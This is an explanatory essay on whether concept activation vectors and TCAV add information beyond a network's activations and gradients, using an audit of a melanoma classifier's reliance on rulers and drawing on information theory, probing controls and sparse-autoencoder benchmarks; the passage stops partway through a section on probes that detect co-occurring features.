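# Do concept activation vectors add information beyond activations and gradients?

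## Activations, gradients, relevance and concept activation vectors

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a neural network's activations, the internal numbers it computes from an input, that represents a property a person has named, such as "striped" or "contains a ruler". An analyst finds the direction by fitting a linear classifier to examples with and without the property. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced CAVs and testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a procedure that estimates whether a network's output responds to the property. Other tools for interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use activations, gradients, or relevance scores that combine the two, and need no labelled examples of a concept.

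Suppose an auditor is checking a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into melanoma and benign, and suspects that it relies on rulers. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes ISIC 2019, a public collection of such photographs, as known for rulers and skin markers beside malignant lesions and colourful band-aids near benign ones, so a network can gain accuracy on it by detecting rulers. *Reveal to Revise* (2023) reports trained networks that did use band-aids, rulers and skin markers. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which surgical skin markings raised a certified network's melanoma scores and reduced its specificity, the share of benign lesions it classifies as benign, from 84.1% to 45.8%.

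The cleanest check would be to photograph every lesion with and without a ruler. That is usually impossible with archived photographs, so the auditor has to use a signal from inside the network instead, and the choice of signal matters a lot. When Rahman and colleagues trained 16 control classifiers, each to detect one known skin structure, their implementation of TCAV identified the right structure for only 11.

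### What a network yields for one photograph

We can split the network at one layer into a lower part, $g$, and an upper part, $h$. The lower part turns a photograph $x$ into a list of numbers $a = g(x)$, and the upper part turns $a$ into a score for one class, here melanoma, so the whole network is $h(g(x))$. The upper part gets all its information about the photograph from $a$. In a convolutional network, the common design for images, a layer is a grid of positions with several channels at each, and the analyst flattens the grid into one vector.

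The *activation* is the vector $a$ itself. For example, a layer of three units might produce $a = (4, 1, 0)$ for a photograph. These numbers mean nothing to the auditor until someone works out what kind of image makes each unit large. Sometimes a single unit is easy to interpret. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a melanoma network in which neuron 403 responds to the measurement scale bar (the ruler). A high activation there is good evidence that information about the ruler has reached this layer, but it doesn't show whether the melanoma score would change if the ruler were gone.

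The *gradient*, $\nabla h(a)$, lists how fast the score changes as each activation changes slightly. If it is $(0.5, -1, 3)$, raising the first unit by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005, and raising the second by the same amount lowers the score by about 0.01. The gradient describes how the upper part of the network responds to the activations, which the activations alone don't show. It is accurate only near the current $a$, and it has one entry per unit, none of them labeled with a concept such as rulers.

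*Relevance* is a share of the score assigned to each unit for this photograph. In its simplest form it is activation times gradient:

$$r_i = a_i \, \frac{\partial h}{\partial a_i}$$

For the example, this gives $(2, -1, 0)$. The third unit has zero relevance because its activation is zero, although the score is more sensitive to it than to either of the others. When $h$ is a weighted sum with no constant term, these relevances add up exactly to the score; otherwise they may not. There are more elaborate rules, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, and *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) counts several of them as variants of gradient explanation.

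Relevance can already answer the auditor's question if the network happens to have a neuron for rulers. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* applies one relevance rule to the scale-bar neuron and finds that the network uses it slightly more for "melanoma" than for the other class. But if information about rulers is spread thinly over hundreds of units, each of which also responds to hair or lighting, no single entry in the relevance list corresponds to rulers.

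### From photographs of stripes to a score for zebras

CAVs are meant for that situation. Kim and colleagues treat the network's state as one vector space and human concepts as another, and propose the CAV as a translation between them. In their standard example, they test whether stripes matter to the "zebra" score of a classifier of everyday photographs.

The analyst first collects two sets of examples, one of striped things of any sort and one of random photographs. "Striped" need not be a class the network was built to recognise, and the photographs need not come from its training data. The sets can be small. Captum's *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for a software library, uses 120 images each of striped, zigzagged and dotted textures, and Kim and colleagues got usable results for some concepts from 30 pictures found with a search engine. The counterexamples can also be other concepts. In many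 of their experiments, Kim and colleagues compared one texture with similar ones, such as stripes with dots and meshes, which gives a direction for what distinguishes stripes from those patterns.

Next the analyst runs both sets through the lower part $g$, stores the activations, and fits a linear classifier to tell them apart. The classifier learns weights $v$ and a constant $b$ such that $v \cdot a + b$ is positive for most striped examples and negative for most random ones. The weight vector $v$ is the CAV. It is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets and points towards the striped side. Scaled to length 1, it records only a direction. According to *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025), the original code defaults to a linear support vector machine, which seeks a wide margin between the two sets; logistic regression is a common alternative,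 and some analysts instead subtract one set's mean activation from the other's. This stage does not use the class "zebra" or the upper part $h$.

Linear classifiers can fit some concepts much better than others. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a melanoma classifier on ISIC 2019, then hand-labelled rulers, dark corners and dark borders in a second collection that already had expert labels for clinical features. With 70 images per concept, the linear classifiers for these possible confounders reached 80–90% accuracy. For the clinical features, accuracy was 50–65% against random images, where 50% is guessing, and 60–75% when the negative examples were images that experts had marked as lacking the feature. The directions for clinical features are therefore shaky compared with the direction for rulers, so ranking the two kinds of concept against each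 other means comparing estimates of quite different quality.

Now the gradient comes in. For one zebra photograph with activation $a$, the *concept sensitivity* is the rate at which the zebra score changes as the activation moves in the direction $v$:

$$S(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{h(a + \varepsilon v) - h(a)}{\varepsilon} = \nabla h(a) \cdot v$$

With the earlier three-unit gradient and $v = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$, the sensitivity is $0.5 \times 0.6 + 3 \times 0.8 = 2.7$. The third unit contributes 2.4 of this, although its relevance was zero. In *Detecting Concepts*, Li explains that $S$ is positive when the angle between the gradient and the CAV is below 90 degrees and negative when it is above. $S$ is a single number for the whole photograph and concept, whereas a saliency map, the older way of using gradients on images, has one derivative per pixel.

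The *TCAV score* summarises these single-image numbers across a class. Here it is the fraction of zebra photographs for which $S$ is positive, so a score of 0.8 means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score in 80% of them. The TCAV score ignores the size of $S$, so a network whose zebra score barely reacts to stripes, but always increases, has a TCAV score of 1. Kim and colleagues note that one could instead use a measure that keeps the magnitudes. At the last layer before the output, $h$ is a weighted sum, so its gradient is the same for every photograph and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Extreme values are also common in practice. Rahman and colleagues got exactly 0 or 1 in 95.8% of cases with the default settings of Captum's implementation.

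The last step is a significance test, which is needed because a linear classifier returns some direction for any two sets of images, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues refit the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new random set each time, and apply a two-sided t-test to the resulting TCAV scores. They accept the concept only if the mean score differs significantly from 0.5, the value expected from a direction with no consistent effect, after correcting for multiple tests. Li describes a version in which the analyst also fits CAVs to pairs of random sets and tests the concept's scores against the scores of those random CAVs. Yeh and colleagues and Nicolson and colleagues also describe this version. It seems better because it measures the baseline instead of assuming it is 0.5.

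Li tests the zebra example on a middle layer of InceptionV3, an image classifier, using 50 images per set, ten random sets and a 5% threshold. "Striped" and "zigzagged" pass, and "dotted" fails. In the original experiments, "dotted" also had a high score for zebras at one layer, and the test removed it. The pass for "zigzagged" is less reassuring, because few people would name zigzags as a defining feature of zebras. Most likely, the directions for the two textures overlap, which Kim and colleagues expected of related textures. The test guards against directions that arise by chance from a particular random set. But if the striped photographs all share some second property, every refit will pick it up, and the score will be consistent and significant but attributed to the wrong concept.

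Refitting is also useful because TCAV scores stay noisy even with more data. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the variance of a CAV fitted by logistic regression falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples, and that the variance of $S$ falls with it. In their experiments, however, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly flat as $N$ grew. They attribute this to images where $S$ is close to zero, because a slight change in the direction of $v$ can flip the sign of $S$, and the score depends only on that sign. They recommend averaging several runs with a modest $N$ to estimate the score, and using a large $N$ to estimate the direction itself.

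A CAV is also specific to one layer, and the choice of layer can change the conclusion. Nicolson and colleagues built a synthetic image set with known rules and tested the concept "cross" at several depths. Although the linear classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate at every layer, the TCAV scores for "cross" indicated a positive influence on the class at one layer and a negative influence at the next. Such complete disagreement occurred in only about 5% of the concept and class pairs in that image set, but an auditor who tests a single layer cannot tell whether the ruler concept is affected.

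### Encoding and dependence

The linear classifier can have high accuracy while the concept scores are contradictory because accuracy and the scores measure different things. A layer *encodes* a concept if the concept can be predicted from the layer's activations. A network *depends* on a concept if changing the concept changes the output. The classifier's accuracy is evidence about whether the layer encodes the concept, but the auditor with the ruler problem wants to know whether the network depends on it.

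A network can encode a concept without using it, as Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) show layer by layer in *ICON decomposition*. They pasted an artificial microscope lens into skin-lesion photographs and compared two networks of the same design, one trained on data in which 40% of the melanoma images had the lens and the other on data without it. They examined both networks on the same photographs, some of which had the lens, and estimated how much of the variation in each layer the lens accounted for. In the early layers, it accounted for a visible share in both networks because it was in the pixels. From about four layers before the output, the network trained without the lens had filtered it out, while in the other network the lens still accounted for a large share of the variation through to the final score.

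An auditor who fitted a linear classifier to an early layer of the clean network could probably separate images with the lens from those without it easily. If they took that accuracy as evidence that the network relies on the lens, they would raise a false alarm. The network's training set had no lens, which is strong evidence against reliance because the network can't have learned the lens as a shortcut, although a dark ring pasted over a photograph might still change the score incidentally. The last two layers provide better evidence. Rane and colleagues put the lens's share there below 1% in all nine of the datasets on which they audited the clean network.

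The same caution applies outside medicine. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a concept from a layer's activations. In their survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) report the standing objection that, because the analyst trains the probe separately from the network, the probe may exploit a correlation that the network never uses. The classifier behind a CAV is a linear probe, so the objection also applies to $v$.

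TCAV projects the gradient $\nabla h(a)$ on $v$, which takes into account the upper part of the network that the linear classifier does not use. If $h$ does not depend on a direction, the sensitivity to it should be near zero. Testing whether $S$ tracks dependence requires experiments on networks whose dependence is at least roughly known, such as the experiment Kim and colleagues ran on photographs with captions written into them.

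A more basic question is what the auditor learns from $v$ and $S$ beyond what the activations and gradients already provide. The vector $v$ summarizes activations, sorted by labels that a person supplied. The sensitivity $S$ is a dot product of $v$ with a gradient that was available before anyone chose rulers as the concept. Both can be computed from the network, the photographs and the labels, without any new observation of how the network behaves.

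## What it means to add information

Whether an auditor learns anything new from $v$ and $S$ depends on what "information" means. If it means Shannon information about whether a photograph contains a ruler, a short proof shows that neither can add any to the activations. If it means information that a limited observer can extract, a CAV can add some, and how much depends on the observer. The auditor mostly wants evidence that the network depends on rulers, and no theorem settles whether $v$ and $S$ add any, because the analyst builds a CAV partly from labels that come from outside the network.

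### Shannon information

Let $C$ be 1 if a randomly chosen photograph contains a ruler and 0 if it doesn't. The entropy $H(C)$ measures how uncertain $C$ is before anyone looks, and equals 1 bit if half of the photographs have a ruler. The mutual information between $C$ and the activations $A$ is the average drop in that uncertainty once an observer knows $A$:

$$I(C; A) = H(C) - H(C \mid A)$$

The activations are a function of the photograph $X$, and the projection $v \cdot A$ is a function of the activations. The data processing inequality states that calculation cannot increase mutual information, so for a direction $v$ that the analyst fixed beforehand, using other photographs,

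$$I(C; v \cdot A) \le I(C; A) \le I(C; X)$$

*On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) gives a concise proof. Write $B$ for $v \cdot A$, and expand the information that $A$ and $B$ jointly give about $C$ in two ways:

$$I(C; A) + I(C; B \mid A) = I(C; B) + I(C; A \mid B)$$

The second term on the left is zero because $A$ determines $B$. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so $I(C; A)$ is at least as large as $I(C; B)$. The projection loses information about $C$ unless it is a sufficient statistic, meaning that the probability of a ruler is the same given $v \cdot A$ as given all of $A$. It is sufficient, for example, if a logistic regression on the activations is exactly the right model of that probability and $v$ is its weight vector.

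With the network fixed, the gradient, the relevance scores and the concept sensitivity $S$ at a photograph are also functions of its activations, so none of them can contain more Shannon information about the ruler than $A$ does.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used this inequality to criticize linear probes and probing in general. They studied BERT, a language model that converts each word of a sentence into a vector that also reflects the surrounding words. If probing means estimating mutual information, they argued, analysts should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, because a more accurate probe gives a tighter lower bound. They then assumed that no two sentences produce the same vectors. One could then in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much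 information about grammar as the sentence does. Because an analyst knows this before fitting any probe, even a perfect probe would reveal something only about language, not about BERT.

Pimentel and colleagues compared how well BERT and fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, predict parts of speech in eleven languages. In English, the uncertainty about the tag was 3.61 bits before seeing either vector. The best probe reduced it to 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, a gain of 0.16 bits for BERT. In Turkish, the measured gain was −0.13 bits, although the true gain cannot be negative, because BERT's vectors determine the word and the word determines its fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the negative figures to probes that had too little data to learn those mappings. They called for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction" but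 did not attempt one.

The argument assumes that every sentence has its own vectors, and this assumption has held up well. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a version of it for decoder-only transformers, the usual design for models that generate text. If the model has smooth components and random starting weights, different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last position, and training preserves this. They tested about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found none that shared a vector, and they recovered 100 prompts exactly from the internal states of a small model. BERT is not a decoder-only model, so these results support the assumption for BERT but don't prove it.

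For image classifiers the assumption is less safe. Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem, and their proof does not cover networks with non-smooth activation functions, which are common in image models. A melanoma network may well lose information about the ruler before a late layer. That would make the right-hand inequality strict, but it wouldn't help the CAV, which is computed from that layer's activations after the information is gone.

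The stronger reply accepts the theorem but denies that it matters. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out that if each sentence is assigned its own arbitrary integer, the integers have the same mutual information with every grammatical property as BERT's vectors do, though nobody would find them equally useful. The paper concludes that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) had made a similar point, that each layer can only lose information about the input and that networks are useful because they turn what remains into a form that a simple classifier can use.

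This reply seems right, and it applies to CAVs as well. The activations add no Shannon information to the pixels, but they are still worth examining. *Before the Choice* (2026), a framework for studying what language models represent in advance, similarly aims to establish how the model organises existing information and might use it, rather than to find new knowledge in the internal states. The inequality therefore rules out the strong claim that a CAV detects something about a photograph that is absent from its activations, but it does not rule out the more interesting claims.

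### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace Shannon's unlimited observer with one who can use only a chosen family of predictors, $\mathcal{V}$. Each predictor $f$ looks at a signal and assigns a probability to every possible value of $C$. If it gives the true value probability $p$, its log loss is $-\log_2 p$, which is 0 for a confident correct answer and 1 bit for a fifty-fifty guess. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach, and usable information is the drop in that loss when the observer gets to see the signal:

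$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid A) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[A](C)\right]$$

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(A \to C) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid A)$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the observer sees nothing. The family must let the observer ignore the signal, so usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, the definition reduces to Shannon's. With a smaller family, the data processing inequality no longer holds, so computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give encryption as an example. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the message's topic, but a reader who cannot break the code learns much more about the topic from the plain text than from the encrypted message, which tells them almost nothing.

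A layer with two units shows the effect exactly. Let its activations $a_1$ and $a_2$ be independent fair bits, and let $C$ be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) uses XOR as the standard case of information that exists only jointly. Together, $a_1$ and $a_2$ determine $C$ and so give 1 bit of information about it, while each alone gives 0.

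| $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_1 a_2$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the observer can use only linear probes, its predicted probability that $C = 1$ is $p = \sigma(w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With all weights at zero, $p$ is one half in every row and the loss is 1 bit. No other weights do better, because the loss is convex and its slope at this point is zero. The slope in $b$ is proportional to the sum of $p - C$ over the four rows, which is zero. The slope in $w_1$ is proportional to the same sum over the two rows with $a_1 = 1$, where $C$ is 0 once and 1 once, so it is also zero. The same holds for $w_2$. The usable information is therefore 0.

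Adding a third unit equal to $a_1 a_2$ leaves the Shannon information at 1 bit, because the new unit is a function of the other two. But $C = a_1 + a_2 - 2a_1a_2$ is now linear in the three units, so a linear probe with large enough weights can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The linear usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit.

The measure depends on the loss as well as the family of predictors. For the original two units, a linear rule that answers 1 unless both bits are 0 is correct in three of the four rows, so an analyst could report 75% accuracy even though the usable information is zero.

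Projecting onto a CAV $v$ also adds nothing for an observer who can fit any linear probe to the activations $A$, because any linear function of $v \cdot A$ is also a linear function of $A$. At best, $v$ is the direction this observer would have found anyway. The projection can help only a weaker observer, such as one who can inspect only one unit at a time. Suppose 100 units have independent noise, and each is higher by 0.2 standard deviations when a ruler is present. Given equal numbers of photographs with and without rulers, the best threshold on a single unit separates them with about 54% accuracy. A threshold on the sum of all 100 units, which is $v \cdot A$ with equal weights, reaches about 84%.

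The sensitivity $S$ differs slightly, because it need not be a linear function of the activations. If the upper part of the XOR network were $h(a) = \tfrac{1}{2} a_1^2 a_2$, the sensitivity in the direction of the first unit would be $a_1 a_2$, the quantity that the linear probe lacked. So $S$ can add usable information about $C$ to the activations. But in this example the new quantity is the first entry of the gradient, so an observer who has the gradient would not need the CAV.

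Real observers also have a limited number of labelled examples, which the definition by Xu and colleagues ignores. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) revises Pimentel's earlier position for this reason, and measures what an observer with given prior beliefs and $N$ labelled examples gains from a signal. Under this measure the data processing inequality fails, and a signal can even hurt. With very few examples, BERT's vectors left the observer worse off than guessing from the frequency of each tag, because the probe overfitted. As $N$ grows, the measure converges to usable information. A CAV could therefore also greatly help an auditor who has only ten labelled photographs, if a colleague had fitted it to a thousand, but the gain would come from the colleague's labels.

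Measuring what a new signal adds to a baseline requires conditioning on the baseline. Hewitt and colleagues fit one probe to the baseline and a second to the baseline together with the new signal, then subtract the first probe's performance from the second's. Comparing the two signals separately can mislead, because the new signal scores lower if it lacks information that the baseline already provides. In ELMo, an older language model, separate comparisons with plain word vectors showed a gain of 0.20 bits about part of speech for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditioning on the word vectors changed the gains to 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent decline between layers was therefore a loss of information that the word vectors already held.

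Choosing the family is harder. A linear probe suits the last layer before the output, where $h$ is itself a weighted sum. At earlier layers $h$ is non-linear and may extract things that no linear probe can. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose giving the probe the same form as the component that reads the activations. They built a probe shaped like one of BERT's attention heads, the components that combine information across words. It extracted 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits about the grammatical structure of English sentences. But none of BERT's actual heads computed weights that strongly resembled that structure. So even with a well-chosen family, usable information is an upper limit on what the component uses.

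### Evidence about dependence

Both definitions so far treat $C$, a fact about a photograph, as the unknown. But the auditor can usually see whether a photograph contains a ruler. The auditor doesn't know $D$, how much the network's melanoma score depends on rulers. One could define $D$ as the average change in the score when someone removes only the ruler.

Information about $C$ is imperfect evidence of $D$, as the lens experiment by Rane and colleagues showed. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes another experiment, in which Ravichander and colleagues trained language models on data where every example had the same value of a property. The property could not help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it. Belinkov also cites work by Lovering and colleagues in which the ease of extracting a property correlated with whether the model's predictions followed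 it. Encoding is therefore probably some evidence of dependence, and the useful question is how much a CAV-based score adds to that evidence.

Let $Z$ stand for the simpler scores an auditor already has and $T$ for a CAV-based score such as the TCAV score. The evidential value of $T$ is the improvement in the best prediction of $D$ when $T$ joins $Z$, which has the same form as conditional probing:

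$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(T \to D \mid Z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(D \mid Z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(D \mid Z, T)$$

Xu and colleagues showed that, for linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian spread, usable information reduces to the variance a linear regression explains. Evidential value is then the extra variance in dependence, $D$, that the regression explains when it includes $T$. Each data point is now an audit of one network for one concept, rather than a single photograph as before. Measuring evidential value therefore requires a collection of audits in which $D$ is known.

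$T$ is a function of the activations, the gradients and the concept labels. The data processing inequality implies that $T$ cannot contain more information about $D$ than all three together, but it can easily contain more than the activations and gradients alone.

### Where the labels come from

The new information in a CAV is its labels, which the analyst supplies. Nothing in the network marks "ruler" as a category.

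In a small example, a layer has two units, one responding to rulers and the other to body hair, and rulers and hair are equally common. The gradient of the melanoma score is $(2, 0)$ for every photograph. An analyst who has only the activations and gradients can tell that the score depends on the first unit and not on the second, but not which unit responds to rulers, because the numbers would look the same either way. The score could therefore depend strongly on rulers or not at all. A few photographs labelled "ruler" or "no ruler" would show which unit responds to rulers.

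An analyst can look at the photographs that activate the first unit most strongly and see the rulers in them, which is how people come to identify a neuron as a ruler detector. Naming what the images share is also a way of supplying labels, though a less systematic one, so it should count as labelled evidence in any comparison.

Two comparisons are therefore possible, and they answer different questions. The first compares a CAV-based score with activations and gradients without labels. It helps an auditor decide whether collecting labels is worth the effort. It can't show that the CAV is a good use of the labels, because only the CAV has access to them. In the two-unit example, almost any method that used the labels would outperform one that didn't.

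The second comparison gives both sides the same labels. The baseline could be the gradient of whichever unit best separates the labelled photographs, or each unit's average relevance in photographs with the concept minus its average in those without. Suppose, with invented numbers, that label-free scores explain 20% of the variance in dependence across many audits, that adding a TCAV score raises this to 60%, and that adding the labelled single-unit gradient instead raises it to 57%. The CAV would appear to add 40 percentage points in the first comparison. But the single-unit gradient, a cruder use of the same labels, adds 37, so only the remaining 3 or so measure what the CAV itself contributes by fitting a direction across all the units.

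The second comparison is fair only if both sides use the same number of labels from the same source, because Pimentel and Cotterell's results show that the amount of labelled data can reverse which signal looks more informative. Belinkov similarly notes that a probe's performance depends on the probing dataset as well as on the model and the classifier. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) matches the labels in this way for language models. It builds a mean-difference direction and a logistic probe from the same activations, with the same 243 positive and 243 neutral examples for each concept, so a difference between the two directions cannot be due to the examples. However, it compares only two kinds of concept direction. Testing whether a direction is needed at all would require a comparison with a method that uses the same labels without a direction.

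The simplest such competitor needs neither activations nor gradients. The auditor subtracts the network's average melanoma score on the labelled photographs without rulers from its average on those with rulers. If rulers mostly appear beside malignant lesions in the auditing dataset, the difference will be large even for a network that ignores rulers. A CAV fitted to the same photographs may have the same flaw, since its direction can pick up features of malignancy along with the ruler. Only audits in which the network's dependence on rulers is known can establish whether projecting the gradient on that direction reduces the error, and by how much.

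## Detecting a concept with a linear classifier or with raw activations

A direction can help an auditor measure a model's dependence on rulers only if it represents rulers. Analysts usually check this by fitting the direction to labelled photographs and measuring how often it detects rulers in new ones. A high detection rate proves little by itself, because the best single unit might do just as well, or the direction might respond to something that often appears with rulers, such as a particular clinic's lighting.

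### Single units and fitted directions

For image networks, the comparison with single units predates the CAV. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau and colleagues used images in which people had outlined objects, textures and other concepts. They found many channels whose strongest responses fell inside the outlines of one concept. They found far fewer after randomly rotating the layer, which keeps all the information but replaces each channel with a mixture of channels. In *Net2Vec* (2018), Fong and Vedaldi fitted weighted combinations of channels to the same kind of outlines. Most concepts needed several channels, and the combinations located them better than the best single channel did.

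The evidence is mixed on whether individual units are easier to interpret than random directions. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) cites work on both sides, including a 2013 study that found that they were not and a later argument that the answer depends on the network's architecture.

Combining units should help most when each one contains only a little of the signal. In the earlier example of 100 noisy units, accuracy rose from about 54% for one unit to about 84% for the sum. A random direction would average only about 53%, even if the analyst knew which way to point it, because it adds the units' shifts with random signs.

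*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared fitted directions with several alternatives in language models. It used two sizes of Gemma 2, an open language model from Google, and 500 concepts at each of four layers. For each concept, another language model wrote 72 training texts expressing it, and 72 ordinary responses served as negatives. The test set also contained harder negatives, which used a related word in a different sense.

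One alternative was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained without concept labels. It learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Each entry acts as a new unit, called a feature, and an automated pipeline writes a description of what activates it. Each score below is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept ranks above a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

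| Method | Labelled examples of the concept | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference direction | yes | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | yes | 0.940 |
| Asking a separate language model | no | 0.929 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labels | yes | 0.917 |
| Classifier on word counts | yes | 0.914 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | no | 0.695 |
| Integrated gradients | yes | 0.426 |
| Input times gradient | yes | 0.246 |

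The two SAE rows come close to the matched comparison we need. Using the labels only to pick one feature from the dictionary raised the score by 0.222, and using them to fit a whole direction added another 0.025. Most of the advantage over the plain SAE therefore came from having labels rather than from fitting a direction. But a dictionary feature isn't an ordinary neuron, so the best raw neuron could do considerably worse.

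The word-count classifier is an even more troubling baseline for concept directions, because it uses nothing from inside the network. Wu and colleagues attribute its success to statistical regularities in text written by a language model, and note that the concept list leans towards individual words and misses more abstract ideas. On this benchmark, a direction scores less than 0.03 higher than word counts, which gives little evidence of what activations add. Harder concepts might show a larger difference between the methods.

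Input times gradient had an AUROC of 0.246, which would become 0.754 if the sign of every score were reversed. The scores therefore did carry information about the concepts, but they tended to be lower when the concept was present. Wu and colleagues took these gradients from a separate classifier they trained on the layer, not from the language model's own output, so the result provides almost no evidence about the gradient that TCAV uses.

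Directions that detect a concept equally well can also differ in how they affect the network. Wu and colleagues added each direction to the activations while the model was generating text, then rated whether the text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and stayed fluent. On a scale from 0 to 2, the mean-difference direction scored 0.239 and the linear probe 0.098, although the two had been indistinguishable at detection. SAE features scored 0.165, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at this task, so their ranking is disputed.

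Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested detection on 113 datasets, most of which other people had built for other purposes. One task was to detect whether a headline ran on the front page. They trained ordinary classifiers on the activations of the last token (a word or part of a word) and a linear probe on the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the two classes. They then selected the method that did best on validation data, as an analyst might. Adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered test performance. Adding them also didn't help on average with as few as two training examples, or when one class was rare. When labels were randomly flipped, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression on raw activations in a direct comparison.

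Their results also show that a weak baseline can easily produce an apparent gain. SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets when both used the last token. When the SAE probes could use each feature's strongest response anywhere in the text, they won on 19.6% of datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues then let the baseline use the whole text too, through a small learned attention mechanism, and the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

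Single features had a few successes. On sentences that a standard grammar dataset had apparently mislabelled, one SAE feature classified better than logistic regression on the activations, which makes sense because a single feature has less freedom to fit wrong labels. But features could be narrower than their names suggested. One that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text, but 0.64 when the text was translated into French.

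Overall, a fitted direction detects a concept well, usually at least as well as a single feature, and more resource-intensive alternatives don't reliably beat it. However, a detector can be accurate for the wrong reason.

### Why accuracy can mislead

With more activations than examples, a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling. Let $Z$ be a table with one row of activations for each of $n$ training images, and let $y$ list their labels, $+1$ for the concept and $-1$ for its absence. If no row is a weighted sum of the others, which is typical when a layer has far more than $n$ units, then

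$$v = Z^\top (Z Z^\top)^{-1} y$$

gives $Zv = y$ exactly. The formula works for any $y$, including labels from coin tosses. Perfect separation of the training images is therefore no evidence that the layer encodes the concept.

The solution isn't unique either. Adding to $v$ any direction perpendicular to all the training activations leaves every training prediction unchanged. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found perfect separation for all 148 visual concepts they tested. They also point out that when separation is perfect, the direction depends partly on the optimiser. Stochastic gradient descent moves towards the separator with the widest margin, while the Adam optimiser reaches a noticeably different one.

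Testing on new images removes the most obvious problem, but a flexible probe can still do much of the work itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. For parts of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. The network had no reason to represent these tags, so a probe could predict them only by memorising which word had which. They defined selectivity as

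$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose one probe scores 97% on real tags and 92% on random ones, and another scores 96% and 75%. Their selectivities are 5 and 21 points. The second probe is slightly less accurate, but its accuracy is much better evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found this pattern in ELMo, where part-of-speech probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer but substantially more selective on the second.

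Another control is to probe a network of the same design with random weights. If the probe does equally well there, its accuracy is not evidence of what the network learned in training. Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that probes on untrained language networks did strikingly well at syntactic tasks when they had plenty of labelled data, but that the effect disappeared with less data. The problem may therefore be somewhat less of a concern for an auditor with only 50 photographs of rulers.

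Neither control reveals whether a probe has learned the concept or something that often appears with it. A "horse" probe that detects pasture would pass both checks, because it would fail on random labels and on an untrained network. Kantamneni and colleagues found such a case in a dataset of human and machine-written text. One SAE feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mostly to full stops. Machine-written texts more often ended with a full stop, and human texts with a space. The logistic regression on the raw activations had also picked up punctuation.

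### Detecting horses without ever seeing one

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues designed an experiment to show how much a CAV can rely on things that often appear with the concept. They used a late layer of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and 148 kinds of object that people had outlined in photographs. For each kind, they fitted a logistic regression to 50 images with the object and 50 without it. They ran this classifier on more images without the object until they had 50 false positives, then trained a second classifier to distinguish these from ordinary negatives.

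The positive examples for the second "horse" classifier were images that the first classifier had mistaken for horses, so the second was trained without any images of horses. The false positives for "car" often showed roads and buildings, and the sky seemed to matter for "building".

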